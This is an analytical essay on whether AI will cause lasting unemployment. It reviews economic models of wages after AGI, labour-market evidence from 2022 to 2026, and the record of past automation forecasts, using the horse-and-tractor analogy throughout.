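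The farmer has one tractor, one horse and 3 acres to plough a day, and he rents out the spare capacity for haulage. Working alone, the tractor spends three-fifths of the day ploughing and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time to haul 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it could haul itself.

Whether a farmer keeps a horse depends on prices. Suppose the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep. If haulage pays 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in $2 a day, which more than covers its upkeep. If more tractors push the rate down to 10 cents, it brings in $1, and the farmer is better off without it. Ploughing is still its best use. Comparative advantage determines what work the horse should do, but not whether that work will cover its upkeep.

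Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. When a reader of the essay asked why this hadn't saved the horses, its author's best guess was that stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's own time had not become cheaper as hay had. People could face a similar problem, since AI could make many goods nearly free without lowering rents.

### Did billions of extra people make labour worthless?

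Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, replies that something like the arrival of AI has already happened. Population growth, cities, transport and telecommunications have brought each worker into competition with tens or hundreds of millions of others over the past three centuries, many of them better at everything. Less skilled workers' incomes still rose greatly, because the most skilled people have limited time and leave other work to them. He adds that workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of national income for at least 200 years, even as machines took over almost everything people did in 1800.

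Unlike AI agents, people have to eat, so they cannot work for long for less than the cost of living, and they spend what they earn on things that other people make. Their number has also grown more slowly. World population has risen perhaps twelvefold since 1700, or less than 1 per cent a year, which gave investors time to build tools and factories for the new workers. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one recent year.

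Readers raised the horse problem too. One accepted that comparative advantage guaranteed him work, but not that the work would pay enough for him to eat. The person who had reposted the essay thought Tabarrok had conceded that this was mathematically possible, and said the important question was how likely such low wages are in practice. That seems right, so the argument depends on how cheap and plentiful AI becomes.

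### Does scarce computing power leave work for people?

The economist Noah Smith believes AI will never be plentiful enough to make comparative advantage irrelevant. He wrote Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2024. When he reposted it in 2026, he explained that he had meant good jobs were possible, not certain.

In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it as a doctor means giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine, so the human keeps the job. Smith argues that more computing power would not change this, because a richer society would spend more on whatever AI does best, which would keep the AI too valuable to use for medicine.

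That conclusion holds only if the engineering work never runs short. Suppose there is enough computing power for all the engineering that is worth $2,000 an hour, and some left over. The best use for the rest may well be medicine. If the price of an hour with the AI then falls to $500, and five hours with a human doctor are worth one with the AI, nobody will pay the human more than $100 an hour, or more than $10 if the AI's price falls to $50.

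So the value of the last unit of computing power matters, rather than the value of the first. Smith may be right that it will stay high for a long time. He points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, and the shortage that Epoch AI described would also help keep the value high. But supply could grow faster than demand, and the value would then fall.

Smith does accept the horse comparison in one respect. Horses became uneconomic partly because they competed with other uses for city land and human time. AI could similarly compete with people for energy, which, unlike computing power, they need to live. It could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. Smith expects governments to prevent this and now favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

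### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with AGI, where a machine with enough computing power can replace any person at any task, including physical and social ones. He assumes that computing power is scarce but grows without limit, and that markets are competitive, so workers earn what they add to output.

Some work is a bottleneck, which means the economy cannot keep growing without more and more of it. Restrepo suggests energy, logistics and science as examples. Other work is supplementary, so the economy can grow even if the amount of it stays fixed. He suggests this is true of hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics. In the long run machines do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. If people alone did one part, that part would stop growing and hold back everything else. Restrepo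 uses the same argument against the view that AI and humans will specialise in different tasks for ever. Some supplementary work may stay with people.

When machines can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker is worth the computing power she saves:

wage = value of one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

Suppose one unit adds $2 an hour to output and replacing a bookkeeper takes 15 units. Hiring her frees those units to produce $30 an hour elsewhere, so competition among employers will raise her wage to $30. They won't pay her $40, because using the 15 units instead would cost only $30. Workers in supplementary jobs that nobody bothers to automate earn less than the value of the units needed to replace them, since otherwise those jobs would be worth automating.

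Cheaper AI does not necessarily lower the bookkeeper's pay. If researchers halved the computing power needed for every kind of work, each unit would produce twice as much, and its price would rise from $2 to $4. Doing the bookkeeper's work would then take 7.5 units instead of 15, which would still cost $30. Her wage falls if AI's efficiency improves faster at bookkeeping than at other work.

Now suppose the economy has 100 such workers, and that computing power keeps growing.

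| Units of computing power | Total wages per hour | Total output per hour | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $3,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
| 13,500 | $3,000 | $30,000 | 10% |
| 148,500 | $3,000 | $300,000 | 1% |

In Restrepo's model, nobody's pay has fallen, but labour's share of income is falling towards zero. This result depends on both of the model's main assumptions. If there were even one kind of bottleneck work that only people could do, their pay would rise as the economy grew, and if computing power stopped growing, labour's share would stop falling.

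How soon any of this could happen depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person, which nobody knows. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second. On those estimates, the world's AI chips in January 2026, equivalent to 15 million Nvidia H100s performing about 10^15 calculations a second each, would match 15,000 to 1.5 million people. By Li and Bye's figures, the chips shipped through 2027 would match hundreds of millions of full-time workers. The chips added after January 2026 are too few to explain a gap that large. Either office work needs far less computing power than a brain uses, or today's agents are a long way from replacing a whole person, and probably both.

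### Why average wages do not fall below their old level

Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below what they were before AGI. To prove this, he imagines a zone without AI. Say average pay was $25 an hour before AGI and then fell to $20. A small group with the old mix of skills could move to the zone, produce what such people used to produce, and earn $25 again. Because they could always do this, employers outside the zone must pay at least $25 on average to keep them.

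The guarantee applies only to the average, so an individual bookkeeper or surgeon can still lose a great deal. How abruptly that happens depends on what is limiting automation. If computing power is scarce, machines take over each worker's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least computing power, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate certain tasks, machines can take over each one as soon as someone finds a method. A worker's pay may then rise well above its long-run level while she is the only one who can do an essential task, and drop suddenly when a machine can do it too.

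The proof also assumes that people in the zone need nothing scarce except their own labour. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if they must compete with the AI economy for finite resources such as land. In that case, the combined total of wages and returns to those resources would still rise, so a farmer who owned her land could gain while her tenant lost. He thinks the danger is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. But a zone without tractors would not have saved the horses, because they still needed stables, pasture and people's time.

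### A model in which wages fall

Replying to readers, the author of the horse essay sketched a model in which people do need something else, namely equipment. Output comes from workers using tools and from fully automated production:

output = *A*ₕ *L*^α *K*ₕ^(1 − α) + *A*ᵣ *K*ᵣ

*L* is the number of workers, *K*ₕ is the equipment they use and *K*ᵣ is the equipment that works without them. *A*ₕ and *A*ᵣ measure how productive each method is, and α is labour's share of the output workers produce with their equipment, usually about two-thirds.

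Investors put their money wherever it earns most. As automated production improves, they buy more robots and fewer tools for people, so each worker produces less. With α at two-thirds, the wage is proportional to *A*ₕ^1.5 ÷ *A*ᵣ^0.5. If automated production improves by 10 per cent a year and human-operated technology by 2 per cent, wages fall by just under 2 per cent a year and halve in about 39 years. To keep wages steady, human-operated technology would have to improve by about 3.2 per cent a year.

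Restrepo's AI-free zone would not rescue these workers, because they would need tractors, buildings and electricity, and investors could earn more from robots. His model omits this problem because it contains only labour and computing power, so his guarantee is less reassuring than it looks.

Wages can also fall in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that Noahpinion summarises. As in Gans and Goldfarb's model, people who can do the remaining tasks stay valuable while machines take over the others. Wages can keep growing if some tasks always need a person, but if machines take over the last one, human labour abruptly stops complementing machines and becomes a poor substitute for them. Wages then collapse, though not to zero. Scarce land and energy can push them down further, while innovation by AI can push them up. Restrepo's model allows for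 a similar collapse, since his guarantee compares wages with their level before AGI, not their peak.

### People own things and can vote

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own part of the AI economy, directly or through pension funds, so wages below the cost of living need not leave them poor. But many people own very little, and whether they end up poor depends on politics.

In the last row of the table, computing power earns $297,000 an hour and labour earns $3,000. A 5 per cent tax on the income from computing power would raise $14,850 an hour, almost five times what the workers earn. Restrepo suggests either paying out the revenue from such a tax as a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

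Workers have often won their share of income by threatening to strike as well as by voting. Restrepo notes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed." People could still vote, but striking would give them little leverage.

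## Which past episode do AI's effects on employment resemble so far?

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, so employers still needed human workers. ChatGPT had been available for four years by then, long enough to ask whether AI's measured effects resemble those of any earlier episode.

| If AI were like... | we would expect... |
|---|---|
| Chinese imports | whole workplaces to close, with the losses concentrated in a few areas |
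| A slowly shrinking occupation | employers to hire fewer young people while existing workers mostly stay |
| The telephone dial | existing workers to end up in worse-paid jobs or none, while young people find other work |
| Early office computers | little visible change in employment for years |

The first two patterns overlap, because plants facing Chinese competition also stopped hiring young people. What separates them is whether the losses cluster in certain places and whether existing workers suffer too. (Detroit would look like the first row locally, but much of the lost work would reappear in other cities.)

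So far AI's effects on employment look most like the slow decline of an occupation. They are also small enough that the national figures resemble those of the early computer years. Economists disagree about how much of the decline in the hiring of young people AI has caused.

### Unemployment fell while jobs disappeared

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, explains how both could happen. A separate survey of households found that only 22,000 more people were in work, while the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by 178,000. The number of unemployed people therefore fell by 200,000.

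*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. The population is ageing and fewer immigrants are arriving, so the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that it needed about 250,000 a month in 2023 and roughly zero by late 2025. A loss of 6,000 jobs is therefore less alarming than it would have been three years ago, but low unemployment is also less reassuring.

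The unemployment rate also leaves out people who lose a job and give up looking, as some of the older telephone operators probably did. And it is a poor measure of how hard it is to find work. About 1.9 million Americans, 28 per cent of the unemployed, have been unemployed for at least 27 weeks. Laura Ullrich of the Indeed Hiring Lab called this the highest share outside a recession since 1950. We would expect this if AI were reducing hiring, but also if employers were cautious for other reasons.

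### Employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs

The best evidence of an effect comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymous records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, as rated by Eloundou and colleagues.

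Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. The researchers' earlier estimate of this shortfall, from data to July 2025, was 15 per cent.

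Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample.

The shortfall came from weaker hiring. Young people in the most exposed jobs also became less likely to leave, by at least as much as those in the least exposed jobs, so employers do not seem to have been pushing them out. Base pay changed little with exposure, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI is most likely to affect.

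How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points more slowly for each standard deviation of such use. The effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly worked with the model, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster than elsewhere.

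This partly matches the evidence on labour-saving technology that Papanikolaou described. In that evidence, however, existing workers' earnings fell, an effect that may take more than four years to appear.

### How much of the shortfall is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Critics have proposed several other causes, the most obvious being higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet, whose work Brookings reviews, found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI were already falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

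Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the payroll result. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations stays at about 18 percentage points. This is weaker evidence against interest rates as the explanation than it looks, because the sensitivity ratings date from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. The gap also kept growing after rates had stabilised and then fallen, which is stronger evidence against that explanation. Interest rates will complicate the next few years of data too. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve is expected to raise its main rate to about 4.1 per cent on 9 December, its second rise since September.

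Over-hiring during the pandemic is another possible cause of the decline. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took relative employment well below its level before the pandemic, which over-hiring does not easily explain. The fall also changes little when technology firms or computer occupations are left out.

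In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) suspect that remote work has reduced the junior share of new hires. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four countries, and argue that it is too early to blame AI because the jobs most exposed to it are often ones people can do from home. But in the payroll records, young people's employment also suffered in exposed jobs that must be done in person, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two teams probably disagree because they use different data.

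Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference, cutting the gap from 18 points to 9. This adjustment is right if employers have become warier of recent graduates because the pandemic disrupted their education, but it wrongly removes part of AI's effect if AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The payroll records are not enough to tell which is true.

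The result may also not apply to the whole country, since ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the census survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Some young people may have found similar work at employers outside the payroll sample.

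Young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind other workers in earlier downturns, without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government records to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in the industries most exposed to AI and in all others. By late 2025, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to the other groups. The same calculation gives about 15 per cent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18 per cent for 2008–09.

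A fall of this size in young people's employment therefore does not prove that AI caused it. But in both earlier episodes older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas this time their employment held up, and there was no recession. We would expect this pattern if employers were hiring fewer people. A hiring freeze for any other reason could produce the same pattern, because it falls hardest on people who do not have a job yet.

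### Little sign yet of a new China shock

If AI were affecting employment as Chinese imports did, we would expect some places to do far worse than others. Employment among the young workers most exposed to AI fell in every region of the United States, by about 21 per cent in the West, 13 per cent in the Northeast, 9 per cent in the Midwest and 7 per cent in the South. It also fell further in states where people use Claude more.

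That gives Chakravorti's "wired belt" some support, although regions this large would also have hidden most of the damage in furniture and toy towns. A fairer test would compare commuting zones. The main payroll sample cannot show whether AI is closing workplaces, because it includes only firms that ADP served throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample. But their main finding is about firms that stayed open and hired fewer beginners, which a town can cope with much more easily than a factory closing.

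### Are experienced workers starting to suffer?

The telephone dial did the most lasting harm to women who had expected to remain operators. Early signs suggest something similar for people who lose their jobs to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are affected most and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This is consistent with the payroll records, because older workers could be no more likely than before to lose an exposed job, yet fare worse than younger ones when they do.

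Economists disagree on whether layoffs have risen. Hyman, von Wachter and others studied unemployment benefit claims in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite that study as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates exposed to AI. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) cites it as consistent with its own finding of no clear effect.

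Hartley and colleagues checked whether job postings and the rate at which workers became unemployed changed more in occupations with higher exposure to AI as it spread. Postings fell slightly more in those occupations and moves into unemployment rose slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error are narrow enough to rule out mass displacement, but not a small effect or one confined to young workers.

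### Workers expect much worse

The same researchers surveyed 25,146 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, the workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 per cent. The average was 25 per cent among people who used AI at work and 18 per cent among those who did not. A minority of worried people pulled up the average, since 53 per cent of the non-users put their risk below 5 per cent.

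People who used AI more tended to be more worried. Among people in similar occupations, an extra ten hours a week with AI was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk. Those who used it for programming or mathematics tended to be more worried than those who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by watching it perform a central part of their job.

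The data so far support their conclusion that these fears "are not borne out", but it is too early to judge the forecasts. They first asked all workers, rather than only AI users, in March 2026, so those two-year forecasts cannot be fully checked until March 2028. Workers do not always overestimate their risk of losing a job. In 2024, Americans told the New York Fed that they had a 13 per cent chance of losing their job for any reason within a year, and the actual rate was about 16 per cent. Still, for the 20 per cent forecast to be right, AI would have to displace around 30 million Americans in two years, far more than current figures suggest.

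### How the computer and internet years compare

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, compared AI's early years with those of earlier technologies. It measured how the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. For instance, if clerks fell from 10 to 8 per cent of all workers and nurses rose from 5 to 7 per cent, 2 per cent of the workforce would be in a different occupation.

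Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix of occupations changed only slightly faster after ChatGPT's release than it had after computers and the internet arrived, and that the faster change began before the release. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from such jobs did not rise. A later Brookings review, which dates the computer era from 1984 and the internet era from 1996, also found no acceleration after ChatGPT. It found that the mix changed faster in the 1940s and 1950s, as people left farming for factories and offices.

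The Yale researchers say their method might miss a small disruption but would detect a very large one. The decline in the payroll records is small by that standard. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. If exposed jobs had kept pace, the sample would have at most about 1.2 per cent more jobs. An effect of that size would hardly show in the national mix of occupations, even though it matters a great deal to people leaving university.

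Danish data allow a more direct test because they identify which workers used AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records up to December 2024. It compares workers who took up chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release, and makes the same comparison between workplaces. It finds no difference in earnings or hours, and can rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

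The work itself had changed, however. In workplaces that supported AI, one user in five had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced or fitting it into the firm's routines. AI users were also slightly more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danes'. Displaced telephone operators fared worse, but the Danes who changed occupation were using the new tool, and most had presumably chosen to switch.

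The Danish study also weakens the case that AI is responsible for the fall in hiring of young people. Entry-level jobs declined in Danish occupations exposed to AI too, but firms that had adopted AI did not drive the decline. In the United States, by contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior hiring slowed inside firms that adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that comparisons between adopters and other firms can miss some effects. For example, a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI next year, but the comparison would count it as a firm without AI.

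Humlum and Vestergaard liken the situation to 1987, when the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The likeness is real but not very informative, because national figures would also show little change if AI never had much effect on jobs, or if it were about to have a large one. For example, a telephone company's payroll looked normal until the day the company switched to dial.

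### Why a company's stated reason is weak evidence

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month. The Economic Innovation Group estimates that Americans lose about 30 million jobs a year to layoffs and closures even in normal times. At that rate, the layoffs attributed to AI make up roughly one in 500.

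The count could easily be too low because it includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which are the main ways AI has reduced employment so far if the payroll evidence is right. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Over a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of American jobs.

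It could also be too high, because companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. As Brookings points out, investors keep asking executives how they will use AI to save money, and a chief executive would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic.

AI is sometimes the real reason for a layoff even though it has not taken over any of the work. Angelo reports that Meta and Microsoft cut staff partly to free up cash for data centres. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said in April that AI was taking "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the jobs. Counting such layoffs as automation would confuse the cost of building AI with its ability to do the work.

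In Challenger's monthly figures, the reasons employers give for job cuts vary widely. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. Changes in AI's ability to do office work cannot explain a 97 per cent fall in five months. A few very large announcements and changes in what companies find it useful to say probably explain much of it.

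### AI investment is creating jobs too

Data centres need builders and electricians. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to them has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the usual trend since 2022. According to Rainey, manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs in November, partly because of AI investment, even though total employment fell.

We cannot subtract 208,000 from 319,000 and conclude that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the first figure is a count of announced job losses and the second is an estimate of growth above a trend. The new jobs also go to different people, since a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician on a building site in Louisiana. And construction work ends when the building is finished. Spending on AI hardware in the United States is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 per cent of GDP. While this spending lasts, it can hide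 job losses elsewhere. If it stopped suddenly, employment would fall even if AI had replaced no workers.

### What the figures rule out

AI had not caused a sudden collapse in American employment by late 2026. Unemployment was low, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was still growing in June. Payrolls, household surveys, job postings, and Danish tax and employment records all indicate that any overall effect was small.

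The more dramatic forecasts could still come true, because their deadlines have not passed. Amodei has warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review. Suleyman predicted that half of entry-level office jobs would go within a year and a half, which means by about the end of 2027. The 11 per cent fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI took more than three and a half years, so job losses would have to accelerate very sharply for him to be right.

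Such an acceleration is possible, because most of the data describe fairly light use of older systems. The Danish records stop in December 2024, when office workers mainly used chatbots to draft and look things up, rather than agents that do long tasks alone. Even now, only 25 per cent of American workplaces use AI, according to the Census Bureau. We cannot infer from this evidence what will happen when most employers have agents that can do a whole job.

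Another reason for caution is that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs, who estimated in October that AI could displace one worker in eleven (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). American factory jobs also disappeared mostly in recessions. If employers do the same with AI, the next recession will provide much more evidence of its effects than several more calm years would, although it will also be harder to tell which jobs were lost because of AI.

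## How much weight should past episodes carry in a forecast?

Goldman Sachs expects employers to delay AI layoffs until a recession, because they did so with earlier automation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that the bank expects another year of few hires and few dismissals. The forecast about recession layoffs is hard to test because it fits both a good year without layoffs and a recession with many. Older forecasts are easier to judge because most of their deadlines have passed.

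### Alarms that did not come true

*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) quotes a forecast that the labour economist Ewan Clague made in 1935, in the middle of the Depression. He wrote that the economy would go on displacing workers faster than it could reabsorb them, until age and death removed the surplus of older workers. By 1944 wartime spending had cut American unemployment to little more than 1 per cent. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, had correctly argued in 1939 that the unemployment of the time had little to do with machines.

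Alarm about automation returned in 1964, when a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. It predicted that computer-controlled machines would produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer people. Congress set up a national commission on automation the same year. The commission found that output per hour had grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1947, compared with 2 per cent before, but it saw no sharp break and expected none within a decade. It blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand, and concluded in 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It still took displacement seriously, and recommended public jobs for people whom nobody else would hire. Unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. When it rose again in the 1970s, productivity growth had slowed, so faster automation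 was not the cause.

A forecast can also seem to come true when something else caused the outcome. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a 1978 BBC programme that warned microprocessors would "cost millions of jobs". British unemployment then more than doubled, to over 3 million. But a deep recession, high interest rates and a strong pound caused most of the increase, and unemployment later fell even as microprocessors spread through offices.

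In the mid-1980s Wassily Leontief, who had compared workers with horses, published a detailed forecast with Faye Duchin. They estimated that if firms adopted computers and robots quickly, the United States would need over 20 million fewer workers in 2000 than it would with 1980 technology. Employment rose from 99 million in 1980 to 137 million in 2000. Their arithmetic may still have been sound, because they were calculating the labour needed to produce a given output. As in the hot-dog economy, people could use the labour they saved to make something else. Leontief and Duchin also expected clerical workers' share of employment to fall steeply, but it fell more slowly than they forecast.

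Mokyr and colleagues recall that in *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval a union leader who predicted that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force could make all the goods people wanted. In 2025, thirty years later, about half of the world's workers, well over 1.5 billion people, were still in farming, mining, construction and manufacturing.

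In the best-known forecast about offshoring, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder estimated in 2007 that 22 to 29 per cent of American jobs were offshorable or would be within a decade or two, meaning that people abroad could do them and deliver the results electronically. He did not predict that firms would move them all. Adam Ozimek, who then worked for the freelancing website Upwork, checked the forecast in 2019 and found no large losses in the occupations that Blinder had rated most offshorable. Americans had begun doing many of these jobs from home. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do remotely, but this was not enough to predict whether firms would move it abroad.

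Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation, over a period that runs until about 2033. By 2025 American employment had grown by almost 20 million since their estimate. This growth does not refute them because, like Blinder, they were estimating what was technically possible. The evidence so far counts more against their ranking of occupations. They gave waiters a 94 per cent chance of being automatable and writers about 4 per cent, but restaurants still employ waiters and AI now writes fluently.

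### Forecasts that were too calm

In 1848 the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill doubted that better methods of production often hurt the working classes as a whole, even temporarily. He may have been right about workers overall, but by then hand-loom weavers had been poor for a generation.

Economists' mild expectations of trade with China had the same weakness. They did not foresee the damage to particular towns, and they had little idea how large the shock would be. In 1999 the US International Trade Commission estimated that the tariff cuts China was offering to join the World Trade Organization would raise American imports from China by about 7 per cent. Those imports roughly tripled between 2000 and 2007. The commission had modelled only the tariff cuts, not the factories that firms would build in China once they could rely on access to the American market.

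Extending a trend into the future also relies on the past, and it can fail just as badly. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes imagined that his generation's grandchildren might work fifteen hours a week. The working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930. Mokyr and colleagues calculate that the same rate of decline would have brought it to 25.4 hours by 2015, when it was actually about 41.

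We cannot calculate a success rate from these cases, because people remember striking forecasts and forget dull ones. But the errors have a pattern. The alarmists were often right about which jobs machines would take, and wrong about national employment because they could not foresee the new jobs. Mokyr and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century economists almost entirely missed the new products and industries that technology would create. The calmer forecasters were mostly right about national employment, but underestimated how badly and for how long particular workers and towns would suffer.

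### Has the alarm always been wrong?

Workers have feared machines for two centuries, but lasting mass unemployment has never followed. Many people draw the simple lesson that it will not follow from AI either.

A run of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule of thumb that if something has failed to happen in *n* similar trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After six false alarms the chance would still be one in eight. It would take 48 to bring it down to 2 per cent, and nobody could list 48 separate episodes. The rule also assumes that each new trial resembles the old ones, and people disagree about whether AI does.

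The reasons the alarms proved wrong are more informative than the number of alarms. Mokyr and colleagues explain that early nineteenth-century machines could replace only a limited range of human activities. They also created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and made new products possible. The weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators. This is a good reason to expect people to keep their jobs when a machine does only some of what people can do. It gives little basis for predicting the effects of a machine that can do nearly all of it, including the work of mechanics and accountants.

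Mokyr and colleagues call it "frighteningly plausible" that AI and robots will have different effects from the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which "could not reason, compare, compute, read, smell, sense, hear". But they argue that people have made such predictions repeatedly, and they cite Rifkin. The signatories of the 1964 memorandum also thought that the machines of their time were unlike any before.

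That is a good reason to distrust the feeling that our own time is exceptional. But it is evidence about people's judgement, and we can also examine the machines directly. A computer in 1964 could not summarise a contract or hold a conversation with an angry customer. AI systems in late 2026 can do both, and they can also write software, which people had to write for the 1964 computer. They still cannot clean a cluttered hotel room as well as an ordinary cleaner. AI can therefore already do work that the machines in the historical record could not, although it does not yet replace people in general.

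People disagree about how capable AI would have to be to cause lasting unemployment. In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that if AI replaced 3 million American lorry drivers, they would find other jobs, as displaced workers have for centuries. In his view, AI would leave them permanently unemployed only if it outperformed them at essentially every valuable task, including caring for people and delicate manual work. He suspects that AI able to do the work of scientists and engineers could arrive before that, in which case unemployment might not be the biggest concern.

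Karnofsky is probably right that automating one occupation, even a large one, would not cause lasting mass unemployment. But he may set the bar for such unemployment too high. A displaced driver might still be able to do useful work but not earn enough from it to live on, just as horses on American farms could still work but no longer produced enough to cover their upkeep.

### What makes an analogy strong?

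In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out when an analogy gives good grounds for a prediction. She listed the features of the two cases in side-by-side columns. Reading across shows which features they share, and reading down shows which features of the known case produced its outcome. A shared feature supports the prediction only if it helped cause the outcome, and the prediction fails if the new case lacks something essential to that cause.

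The comparison between AI and farming looks like this in her format:

| | Farming in the twentieth century | Office work and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | Machines greatly cut the hours of work needed to grow food | AI greatly cuts the hours needed for many tasks |
| Pace | The farm share of employment fell over about a century | Unknown |
| Where people went | Factories and offices, whose work farm machines could not do | Unknown, and AI can do much of the office work |
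| Outcome | No lasting national unemployment | Unknown |

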